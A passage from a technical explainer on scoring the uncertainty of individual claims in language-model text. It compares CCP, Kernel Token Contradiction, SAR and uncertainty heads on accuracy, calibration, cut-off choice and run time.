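| Product | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Length-normalised product | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The ROC-AUCs differ by at most 0.02, and each has a margin of error of 0.03, so this test alone is weak support for the product. In August 2026, however, Dentan and colleagues compared the product with the mean, the geometric mean and the maximum uncertainty (equivalent to the minimum CCP), using 16 models and four languages. The product also worked best there, for every score they tested, including CCP.

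The PR-AUC of 0.13 for the minimum is hard to explain. About 22% of Vicuna's claims were unsupported, so random guessing would give about 0.22, and a ranking with a ROC-AUC of 0.64 should score higher. The paper doesn't discuss the figure, so the ROC-AUC is a safer basis for comparison.

### The length effect

The product gives the two invented claims almost the same uncertainty, although only the shorter one contains a seriously doubtful word. This is reasonable if the longer claim has ten separate details, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, because such a claim is risky. But if the NLI model has misclassified a few harmless wordings as contradictions, the small doubts don't reflect uncertainty about the facts, and the claim looks uncertain only because it is long.

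The minimum avoids this problem, since it gives the longer claim 0.05 and the shorter one 0.35. Neither study tested why it still did worse, but three reasons seem likely. First, the minimum reflects only the most doubtful word in a claim. If the day, month and year of a birth each have a CCP of 0.65, the minimum gives an uncertainty of 0.35, the same as if only one of them were doubtful, while the product gives 0.73. Second, a single wrong label from the NLI model can determine the whole score. Third, if several claims share their most doubtful word, such as a person's surname, the minimum gives them the same score and so cannot rank them.

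The minimum also did poorly when Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, combined claim scores into one score for a whole response. Using the minimum instead of the average lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They suggest that the minimum may still suit high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

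Length matters more when the product covers a whole answer. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) measured how well scores identify poor answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. CCP scored 0.59 on answers of one or two characters and 0.36 on those longer than 210. Raw probability fell further, from 0.71 to 0.26. The long answers came from different tasks than the short ones, so length may not be the only cause. But length should affect CCP less than raw probability, because CCP moves the scores of harmless words closer to 1.

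A claim's length also depends on how the program splits the text. Suppose "She was born in Rome in 1958" is one claim, and "Rome" and "1958" each have a CCP of 0.80. The claim's uncertainty is then 0.36. If the program splits the sentence into two claims, one for the place and one for the year, each has an uncertainty of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.30 would flag the combined claim but neither of the separate ones.

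### Function words

Function words such as "in" and "the" rarely express a fact, so CCP gives them a score of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Fadeeva and colleagues identify these words using the stop word list in NLTK, a text-processing library. With this rule, ROC-AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.66 and PR-AUC from 0.23 to 0.24.

Some function words affect whether a claim is true, including "not", "before" and "after", which are all on NLTK's English stop-word list. Suppose a model writes "She left the party before the war", with a probability of 0.55 for "before" and 0.45 for "after". The two versions contradict each other, so the CCP of "before" should be 0.55. The rule sets it to 1, and if the other words also have a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty falls from 0.45 to 0.

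The rule ignores function words only when they appear in the text, so they still count as alternatives. If the model writes "She was married" and "not" is an alternative to "married", the NLI model compares "She was married" with "She was not", and the contradiction lowers the score. If the model writes "She was not married", the rule ignores any uncertainty at "not". Uncertainty about whether to negate a claim is therefore easier to detect when the text leaves out the "not".

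A user can remove negations, words for time order and words such as "over" and "under" from the list. Neither study tested this, so the results are worth comparing with and without the change. It is also worth checking that the software applies the rule at all, because LM-Polygraph's code for labelling claim alternatives treats function words like any others. The exception has to be made in a later step.

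### Choosing a cut-off

Fadeeva and colleagues use a validation set, a collection of claims already labelled true or false, to choose the cut-off for flagging claims. In their datasets, the share of false or unsupported claims ranged from 6% for Yi 6b in Chinese to 30% for the hand-checked English claims.

The following invented example has 1,000 validation claims, of which 150 (15%) are false. Its ROC-AUC is about 0.69, which is typical for CCP.

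| Cut-off | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 105 | 340 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 170 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 68 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 17 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

At a cut-off of 0.6, the program flags 113 claims, 45 of which are false. Precision is 45/113, or 0.40, and recall is 45/150, or 0.30. The other 105 false claims are among the 887 unflagged ones, so about 12% of unflagged claims are false, compared with 15% of all claims.

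The best cut-off depends on how many false alarms readers will tolerate. One reasonable approach is to set a minimum precision and choose the cut-off with the highest recall that meets it. If readers will accept three false alarms for every two errors found, which is a precision of 0.40, the best cut-off in the table is 0.6. Even with 1,000 labelled claims, the 95% confidence interval for the precision of 0.40 is about 0.31 to 0.49, so the figures are approximate.

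Precision also depends on the share of false claims. At a cut-off of 0.6, the program in the example flags 30% of false claims and 8% of true ones. If those rates stay the same, precision falls to 0.19 when 6% of claims are false and rises to 0.62 when 30% are. A user should therefore choose the cut-off on text from the same language model and the same kind of task, and choose it again after changing the NLI model or any other part of the calculation.

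Without labelled claims, a user can flag a fixed share of claims, such as the most uncertain tenth. Bouchard and colleagues removed claims this way, using percentiles of scores based on several sampled responses instead of CCP. Removing the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 1,000 claims, that removes roughly 230 false claims and 270 true ones. This method also flags just as many claims when the text has no errors.

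### Marking words in the text

Claims can share words, so when the program highlights flagged claims, Fadeeva and colleagues leave a word unmarked if it also belongs to a reliable claim. Suppose a biography states Lanny Flaherty's profession and date of birth in one sentence, and the program flags only the date. His name belongs to both claims, so it stays unmarked, and the program highlights only the words about his birth.

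This makes the doubtful fact easier to find, but it can hide the source of the doubt. Suppose two claims share a word with a CCP of 0.72. The first has no other doubtful words, so its uncertainty is 0.28. The second also has a word at 0.95, which raises its uncertainty to 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.30, the program flags only the second claim. It highlights the word at 0.95 but not the shared word, which is much more doubtful. If every word of a flagged claim also belongs to reliable claims, the program highlights none of it. Showing a list of flagged claims beside the text would solve both problems.

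### Why the score is not a probability of error

A claim's uncertainty, like the CCP of a single word, is not a probability of error, so a score of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance that the claim is false. The language model's overconfidence, the NLI model's errors, the limited number of alternatives and the length effect all move the score away from the true error rate. In the 2024 study, the claim "Ray Charles incorporated elements of Latin music into his sound" had an uncertainty of 0.716 but was true. "Hawking showed an early aptitude for science" had an uncertainty of only 0.185, but the annotators marked it false.

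The validation claims from the example show what the scores mean in practice:

| Claim uncertainty | Claims | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 555 | 45 | 8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 132 | 30 | 23% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 72 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.8 and above | 41 | 24 | 59% |

A score of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 29% here. Scores are calibrated when they match the observed rates. Expected calibration error is the average gap between scores and observed rates, weighted by the number of claims in each band. If the average score in each band is the band's midpoint, the expected calibration error here is about 0.12.

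Fadeeva and colleagues left calibration for users to do afterwards, and they argue that calibration alone does not show how well a score works for fact-checking. This is right as far as detection goes, because a program that gave every claim in the example a score of 0.15 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which claims were wrong. But calibration matters to anyone who shows readers a percentage or has to decide which claims are worth the time to check. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes ten, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. In the table, this applies to every claim with a score of 0.2 or more, a cutoff that is not obvious from the raw scores.

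### Calibrating the score afterwards

Vashurin and colleagues describe two ways to turn raw scores into more meaningful ones, both of which need labelled data. The first divides the data into bands, as in the table, and replaces each score with the average result in its band. But chance can put the bands out of order, so that a claim with higher raw uncertainty looks safer. The second, based on isotonic regression, fits a curve that keeps the original order.

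Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the standard form of isotonic regression. With confidence scores uᵢ and labels yᵢ, where 1 means true and 0 means false, it finds the function f that never decreases and has the smallest total squared error:

Σ (f(uᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If neighbouring scores have results in the wrong order, the method gives them the same average value. This can create ties, but it never reverses the order of two claims. Calibrating CCP this way therefore makes its scores easier to interpret without making it much better or worse at finding errors.

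Calibration can change the ranking when a method combines several scores. The 2025 study introduced FRANQ, a method for answers that a language model writes using retrieved documents. FRANQ combines one score meant for claims that the documents support with another for claims that they don't, and weights them by how likely the documents are to support the claim. In the test on long answers, calibrating each score on its own kind of claim raised PR-AUC for all four models, but calibrating both on all the claims together lowered it for two of them. A calibration curve that fits one kind of claim may be wrong for another, so a user of CCP should check, for example, whether dates and occupations with the same score are equally likely to be false.

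FRANQ's performance on long answers peaked with about 300 labelled claims, which is encouraging for CCP, although FRANQ's scores for long answers come from raw probabilities. The top of the scale needs the most data because few claims score that high. In the example, the 59% error rate above 0.8 is based on 41 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 74%.

Calibration also depends on the share of all claims that are false. In the example, 29% of claims scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 are false, but this would be 13% if only 6% of all claims were false, and 50% if 30% were.

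### Recent findings on calibration

Published tests of other claim scores give little reason to treat raw scores as probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues tested scores based on sampled responses, but not CCP, with five language models and two datasets. Most of the scores were at best moderately calibrated at the claim level and rarely had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and three had errors above 0.6. The researchers conclude that the best of these scores are useful for ranking and filtering claims but less so for estimating probabilities.

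*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) examined seven language models on three datasets and found that models which seemed well calibrated on whole responses were poorly calibrated on single claims. One possible reason is that overconfidence in some claims and underconfidence in others can cancel out when averaged.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, found that a detector's calibration can be a poor guide to its ranking performance. One detector had the second-highest ROC-AUC of six, 0.638, despite a calibration error of 0.372. The best-calibrated detector, with an error of 0.083, came fourth by ROC-AUC. A user who wants good flags and meaningful percentages therefore has to measure both ranking and calibration.

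*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the language model to express its uncertainty about each claim in a long answer. It trains calibration separately from factual accuracy because the two interfered with each other when trained together. This requires changing the model, whereas a calibration curve for CCP needs only labelled claims and their scores.

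## What it costs to run, and scores that do without the inference model

The NLI model accounts for most of the extra time CCP needs. With K alternatives, including the written word, each word needs K − 1 comparisons, or K if the program also compares the word with itself. Running the NLI model in both directions doubles this number.

Suppose a biography has five sentences with four claims each, and each claim uses seven words from its sentence. That makes 140 words to score, counting a word again for every claim it belongs to. If each word has ten alternatives, including the word itself, and is compared with the other nine in both directions, the NLI model runs 140 × 9 × 2 = 2,520 times.

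If two words in each claim are function words, which score 1 automatically, 100 words remain and the total falls to 1,800 runs. Caching the NLI model's labels for reuse saves more. If the four claims in a sentence all begin with the person's first name and surname, the model receives the same texts for those two words each time. With caching, the program scores ten name words instead of 40, which leaves 70 words and 1,260 runs.

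A program could also skip the NLI model for words that the language model was nearly certain about. A word's CCP is never lower than its probability, so the NLI model can change the score of a word with a probability of 0.99 by at most 0.01. The probability threshold for skipping has to be high because small errors add up. If a claim had ten such words and the program set the CCP of each to 1, it could understate the claim's uncertainty by nearly 0.10.

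### Why the published run times differ

In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues timed CCP on 100 English biographies by Mistral 7b. Generating and scoring the text took 18.5 seconds with raw probability, 20.1 seconds with CCP using the standard NLI model of 350 million parameters, and 19.1 seconds with CCP using an NLI model of 22 million parameters. CCP added about 8% to the time with the larger model and 3% with the smaller one. The margins of error were 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, so the 3% is very approximate.

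In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues got a similar result, 8.6%, on 800 longer texts. But in the tests by Dentan and colleagues, running CCP with the same NLI model often took longer than generating the answer.

| Test | Texts | GPU | Time added by CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024 | 100 biographies | V100 | 8% |
| Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025 | 800 long texts | RTX 5880 Ada | 8.6% |
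| Dentan and colleagues, MUCH, 2025 | 4,873 short answers | A100 | 117–197% |
| Dentan and colleagues, August 2026 | Short and long answers | A100 | 88–163% |

Claim splitting doesn't explain the gap. The first two tests left out the time it takes. MUCH included it, but its rule-based splitting program added only 0.2%.

The times per token are more informative. On MUCH, the language models took about 28 milliseconds to generate a token, and CCP took about 35 to score it. The 2024 times are probably averages for one biography of 256 tokens. If so, generation took about 72 milliseconds per token and CCP about 6. Generation was then 2.6 times as fast on MUCH, which used a newer GPU (an A100 rather than a V100) and some smaller models. Faster generation makes any added time a larger percentage, but CCP also took more than five times as long per token on MUCH, despite the better GPU.

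Batching is the most likely reason. A GPU is more efficient when it handles many comparisons at once, and Fadeeva and colleagues processed each biography in a single batch. Dentan and colleagues don't report their batch size, and an answer of about 25 tokens has few comparisons to batch. They also gave the NLI model up to eight tokens on each side of the target, which makes the texts longer than most claims.

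The August 2026 results suggest that the GPU was not fully occupied. Going from 10 to 24 alternatives requires 2.6 times as many comparisons, but the added time rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. An NLI model a fifth of the size still took 30% to 45% as long. Much of the time may therefore have gone into preparing texts and starting small batches.

The measurements are also noisy. On MUCH, a three-token window added 147% and an eight-token window added 124%, although the three-token window's texts are shorter. In an August 2026 measurement, the same three-token setting added 88%. A user should therefore time CCP on the intended hardware, with batches as large as memory allows, before rejecting it as too slow.

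Without a GPU, CCP is much harder to justify. The table gives the August 2026 results for all the NLI models and for three scores that take less compute. The ranges cover different windows and, for CCP, different numbers of alternatives.

| Score | Time added with a GPU | Time added with a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| CCP, 350M NLI model | 88–163% | 1,149–3,735% |
| CCP, 100M NLI model | 46–72% | 369–1,164% |
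| CCP, 70M NLI model | 40–49% | 189–718% |
| SAR, 350M NLI model | 11–16% | 216–410% |
| SAR, 100M NLI model | 6–8% | 79–135% |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | – | 5.7% |
| Token entropy | – | 2.8% |

The fastest setting of CCP with the 100M model would add about five seconds on a GPU, or 37 on a CPU, to an answer that takes ten seconds to generate. The 70M model is not a good alternative, since it has only two labels and ranked claims poorly.

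The CPU was an Apple M4 Pro, while the language models apparently ran on A100 GPUs. Running both on a CPU would lower the percentages, because generation would be slower too.

### Kernel Token Contradiction

Kernel Token Contradiction replaces the NLI model with a table of word neighbours prepared in advance. To build the table, a program splits a large part of Wikipedia into tokens, counts which tokens appear immediately before or after each one, and keeps each token's most frequent neighbours. Dentan and colleagues recommend keeping three to five. Building the table takes a few minutes on a CPU, but a language model with a different tokenizer needs its own table.

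The method treats two tokens as contradictory if they share many neighbours. "699" and "499" can replace each other in most sentences about prices, so they tend to appear next to the same tokens. A year and a place usually appear next to different ones. For two candidates i and j, the non-contradiction score is

w = 1 − (number of shared neighbours) / (number of neighbours kept)

If the two tokens each have four neighbours and share three of them, w is 0.25. If one token is the beginning of the other, w is always 1.

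The calculation at each position then has four steps:

1. Build a graph in which the 24 most probable tokens are points and each pair has a link of strength w.
2. Compute the heat kernel of the graph, exp(−τL). The matrix L, called the Laplacian, has the total strength of each point's links on its diagonal and −w for each pair elsewhere. The kernel describes how heat placed on one token would spread along the links in a time τ, usually 0.2 or 0.3. Heat spreads easily between tokens that don't contradict each other.
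3. Multiply each entry of the kernel by √(pᵢpⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of the two tokens, and rescale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1.
4. Compute the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. A high value means high uncertainty.

In the simplest case, there are only two candidates, each with a probability of 0.5. The matrix after step 3 has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and r/2 in the other two, where r is the heat that reaches the other token divided by the heat that stays. Its eigenvalues are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2.

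If the two tokens contradict each other completely, w is 0 and no heat passes between them. Then r is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69, the same as token entropy. If they don't contradict each other at all, w is 1 and, with τ = 0.3, r is 0.29. The eigenvalues are then 0.65 and 0.35, and the score is 0.65.

The difference is small because two points have only one link between them. With 24 candidates, heat can also travel through the other 22, even if their probabilities are close to zero. The next table applies the formula to both cases, again with two likely tokens at 0.5 each.

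| Contradictions | Score with 2 candidates | Score with 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Only between the two likely tokens | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Between all candidates | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The method therefore works best when nearly all the candidates are alternatives for the same fact. After "$1,", most of the 24 candidates are probably numbers, and the score is high. After "She studied", the likely tokens might be "painting" and "acting", alongside many improbable ones such as "in" and "at". Heat passes from "painting" to "acting" through the improbable ones, so the score can be low even though the two likely answers conflict. CCP avoids this problem because an improbable alternative adds almost nothing to either of its sums.

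Dentan and colleagues checked the neighbour counts on 300 word pairs. Synonyms had an average w of 0.86, and pairs of related but distinct things averaged 0.57, so the counts reflect more than how similar two words are. But the second group ranged from 0.24 for months to 0.83 for animals. The last column of this table gives the final score if every pair among the 24 candidates had the average w, with τ = 0.3 and two likely tokens at 0.5 each.

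| Word pairs | Average w | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| All related but distinct pairs | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Animals | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Synonyms | 0.86 | 0.11 |

If the model split its probability between different months, the score would be nearly at its maximum, but a split between different animals would score about the same as a split between synonyms. Combining many pairs helps with isolated errors, but not when the counts are wrong for a whole category.

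The graph improves modestly on token entropy. With only the probabilities, the researchers' formula reduces to token entropy, and PR-AUC over the whole ranking was 0.452. Adding the graph raised it to 0.476 at the best setting. Using the graph without the probabilities gave 0.404.

The method is faster than CCP and doesn't depend on a classifier trained on English, but it is somewhat less accurate over the whole ranking and doesn't take into account which candidate the model wrote.

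### SAR

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", reduces the influence of words that carry little meaning. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, illustrate the problem with the answer "density of an object" to a question about mass and volume. Only "density" answers the question, but a word such as "of" can contribute most of the measured uncertainty.

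To find a token's relevance, SAR removes it from the text and uses a second model to measure how similar the two versions are. Relevance is 1 minus this similarity. The program rescales the relevances to add up to 1 and uses them as weights:

SAR = −Σ (relevance of token × ln of its probability)

The following probabilities and relevances are invented.

| Token | Probability | −ln of probability | Relevance | Contribution |
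|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| of | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| an | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| object | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

SAR is 0.19, while the plain average, which gives all four tokens equal weight, is 0.51. If "density" had a probability of 0.20 and "of" had 0.90, the plain average would still be 0.51, but SAR would rise to 1.16.

SAR still needs a second model, but only for one comparison per token, while CCP with ten alternatives needs nine. This fits the measured times: SAR took about an eighth as long as CCP with the large NLI model and ten alternatives. Duan and colleagues used a sentence-similarity model for the comparison, while the tests on MUCH and in August 2026 used an NLI model's entailment score.

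SAR also needs only the probability of the written token, so it can work with a commercial service that doesn't return alternatives. But its score doesn't reflect why a relevant word had a low probability. If the model divided the probability between "painting" and "art", SAR counts the uncertainty in full, just as it would for "painting" and "acting". SAR ranked claims slightly less accurately than CCP in both tests by Dentan and colleagues.

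Those tests used only SAR's token weights. The original method also samples several answers and lowers the uncertainty of those that resemble the others, which brought most of the benefit for whole answers. On four instruction-tuned models and two sets of questions, Duan and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.678 with token weights alone and 0.727 with the comparison of answers alone. An unweighted sum over the tokens reached 0.675, or 0.644 after dividing by length. Sampling more answers would remove much of SAR's speed advantage.

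### Uncertainty heads

An uncertainty head is a small network trained to detect false claims from signals inside the language model. The head by Shelmanov and colleagues has about 10 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. It takes as input the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights from each token to the few tokens before it, combines them across the text, and returns one score per claim.

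Most of the money and computing time goes into training the head, before it is used. To train one for Mistral 7B, the researchers had the model write 3,300 biographies, then had GPT-4o split them into 57,671 claims and label each one. Labelling cost about $100, and training, including a search for good settings, took around 150 GPU hours. Once trained, the head added 4.9% to run time, compared with 8.6% for CCP in the same test. It used 40 MB of GPU memory, while CCP's NLI model used 1,546 MB.

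The researchers trained the head on biographies and then tested it on eight topics. The table gives PR-AUC for Mistral 7B.

| Topic | Guessing | CCP | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
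| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The head scored higher than CCP on every topic, including the seven it was not trained on. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also scored higher than CCP in Russian (0.58 against 0.49), Chinese (0.54 against 0.44) and German (0.44 against 0.31).

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, so the head could learn to imitate GPT-4o's mistakes, while CCP could not. This probably exaggerates the head's lead somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a PR-AUC more than twice as high on books and events. All the topics also called for long factual descriptions of famous things, so the results may not apply to a very different task.

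On the biographies used for tuning, a head that read attention weights and probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.64, while one that read only hidden states, the numbers a model passes from layer to layer, reached 0.58. The researchers think hidden states contain too much information about the topic, which makes a head fit its training data too closely. But a head that needs attention weights has the same practical drawback as Focus, since providers' software often doesn't supply them.

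Hidden states avoid that problem, and newer methods still use them. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) built heads for two Persian medical models, using only hidden states as input. INTRA, the classifier by Vazhentsev and colleagues, computes a separate score for a claim from each middle layer's hidden states, then combines the scores. The same researchers warn that trained detectors often perform worse on data unlike their training examples.

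### Choosing a method

Without a GPU, Kernel Token Contradiction is the best choice if the alternative tokens are available. Token entropy takes half the time and is much simpler to implement, so it is a reasonable starting point. CCP is practical on a CPU only for occasional texts whose scores aren't needed quickly. With a GPU, there is less reason to avoid CCP, especially for long texts scored in large batches.

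**Few false alarms.** Kernel Token Contradiction has the best result on human-labelled claims, and CCP does about as well on the larger automatically labelled set. An uncertainty head may do better than either, but no published test appears to compare one with Kernel Token Contradiction. For a user with a few hundred labelled claims, it is worth testing the available methods on them, because the top methods have ranked differently on different datasets.

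Kernel Token Contradiction does not use the English-trained NLI model and has been competitive in English, French, German and Spanish. Its developers have not tested it in other languages. An uncertainty head is promising for Russian and Chinese, even when trained on English data. Otherwise, CCP with a multilingual three-label NLI model is a sensible choice, and it also lets a user see which alternatives conflicted with the text.

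CCP, Kernel Token Contradiction, SAR and token entropy need no labelled claims for training, although a user still needs some to choose a good cut-off. If the user has a GPU and no other constraint, CCP is the best-supported of the four for ranking all the claims in a text. Shelmanov and colleagues have released trained heads for several Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so users of those models don't need training data either. Each head works only with the model it was trained with, so users of other models would have to train their own.
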